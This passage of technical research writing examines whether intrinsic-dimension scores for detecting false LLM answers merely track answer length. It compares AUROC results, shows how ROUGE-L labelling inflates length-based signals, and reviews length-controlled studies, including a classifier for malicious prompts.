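An answer's length is a fairly good sign of whether it is true. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, using TriviaQA, SQuAD without its passages, and NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Another language model judged the answers. False answers tended to be longer than true ones and more varied in length. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds text to keep a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others.

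They compared three length scores with established detectors. The table gives average AUROCs with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Effective rank of the hidden states | 0.678 | 0.697 |
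| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

Effective rank, the exponential of the eigenvalue entropy, is the score most like an ID estimate. It outperforms the length of one answer by only 0.007 on Llama and 0.004 on Mistral, and its correlation with length is 0.76 on Llama and 0.80 on Mistral. The correlation arises partly because a set of vectors cannot span more directions than it has members, so a three-token answer has an effective rank of at most 3. Nearest-neighbour estimates have no such strict limit, but a within-text ID of a short answer would also depend heavily on its length.

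### How labels create a signal

Answer length looks like a much better detector when the labels come from word overlap than when they come from another model's judgements. Without worked examples in the prompt, the length of one answer had an average AUROC of 0.908 on Mistral under ROUGE-L labels, higher than that of any established detector. It fell to 0.644 when the other model's judgements were the labels. On Llama it fell from 0.790 to 0.643.

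The formula for ROUGE-L shows why. If an answer has L words, the reference has R, and the longest sequence they share has S, the usual score is 2S/(L + R). Since S cannot exceed R, the score is at most

2R/(L + R)

Yin and colleagues required a score of at least 0.5, which an answer can reach only if it is no more than three times as long as the reference. If the reference is one word, any answer of four or more words is therefore labelled false, even if it is correct. Janiak and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, which allows answers of up to five words for a one-word reference.

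Mistral answered 39.0% of the NQ-Open questions correctly without worked examples when the other model judged the answers, but only 7.8% when ROUGE-L did. If the other model's judgements are right, ROUGE-L labelled at least four fifths of the correct answers false. Those judgements are imperfect, but on 200 answers they matched human ratings far better than ROUGE-L did. Janiak and colleagues picked answers on which the two methods disagreed, so that test exaggerates how often ROUGE-L is wrong in general.

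An invented example shows how such labels could make ID look like a sign of truth. Suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Every long answer has a higher LID than every short one, but among answers of the same length, LID is unrelated to truth. With accurate labels, the AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose that word overlap labels all the long answers false:

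| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled true | 50 | 0 |
| Labelled false | 50 | 100 |

Two thirds of the answers labelled false are long and have a higher LID than every answer labelled true. The other third are short and have a higher LID than a randomly chosen answer labelled true half the time. The AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83, although LID contains no information about truth.

Something like this may have raised the 2024 LID scores, but it probably doesn't fully explain them, because they changed little when Yin and colleagues used labels based on meaning. Length would still have some influence even with better labels, because false answers really do tend to be longer. To find out how much of the LID score came from length, one would have to score the same Llama 2 answers by length alone.

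On newer models, LID does not seem to simply measure answer length. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the length of a single answer gave Janiak and colleagues an AUROC of 0.673 without worked examples, while LID gave Wang and colleagues only 0.497. Both studies used the same version of the model and similar prompts asking for brief answers, so LID should have done better if it closely followed length. Llama is less informative because so many of its answers ran to the same 30-token limit, though cutting them after the first sentence raised LID's average score only slightly.

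### Comparisons at equal length

Some of the main experiments controlled length and others did not:

| Study | Length of the texts | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold | 150 tokens | Memorised and other texts |
| Du and Tanaka-Ishii | 20,000 tokens | Models that recalled names and models that did not |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | 1,024 tokens | Texts with different surprisal |
| Janapati and Ji | Grows with the number of examples | Numbers of worked examples |
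| Yin and colleagues | Varies between answers | True and false answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 30 tokens, or one sentence | True and false answers |

Differences in text length therefore cannot explain why Arnold's results are the opposite of Du and Tanaka-Ishii's. But neither study compares recalled and guessed answers within one model. No study appears to have reported a difference in ID between true and false answers, or between recalled and guessed ones, among answers of the same length.

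The closest test concerns malicious prompts. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a classifier on the ID profiles of individual prompts to separate malicious ones from harmless ones. It was right 90–94% of the time on three collections of prompts with 500 to 1,000 tokens. That range is wide enough for the two groups to differ in length, which could affect their IDs. They also tested narrower ranges:

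| Prompt length in tokens | First collection | Second collection | Third collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | 79% | 60% | 89% |
| 200–300 | 85% | 68% | 89% |
| 300–400 | 87% | 59% | 89% |
| 400–500 | 91% | 68% | 88% |
| 500–600 | 97% | – | 97% |

ID profiles can thus separate some groups of similar length. In the second collection, though, accuracy fell from 92% in the wide range to 68% or less in the narrow ones. Shorter prompts make the estimates less reliable, so this drop doesn't prove that the classifier relied on length. In the third collection, the harmless texts came from the Pile, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the type of text instead of malicious intent.

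An experimenter could do the same for answers by calculating the AUROC using only pairs of a true and a false answer with the same number of tokens. In the invented example, this gives 0.5, because only the short answers form such pairs. Answers with the same number of tokens could still differ in their final words, so the answers in each pair should also end in the same word where possible.

Measuring ID at the end of the prompt avoids the problem of answer length, so only the lengths of the prompts would need matching.
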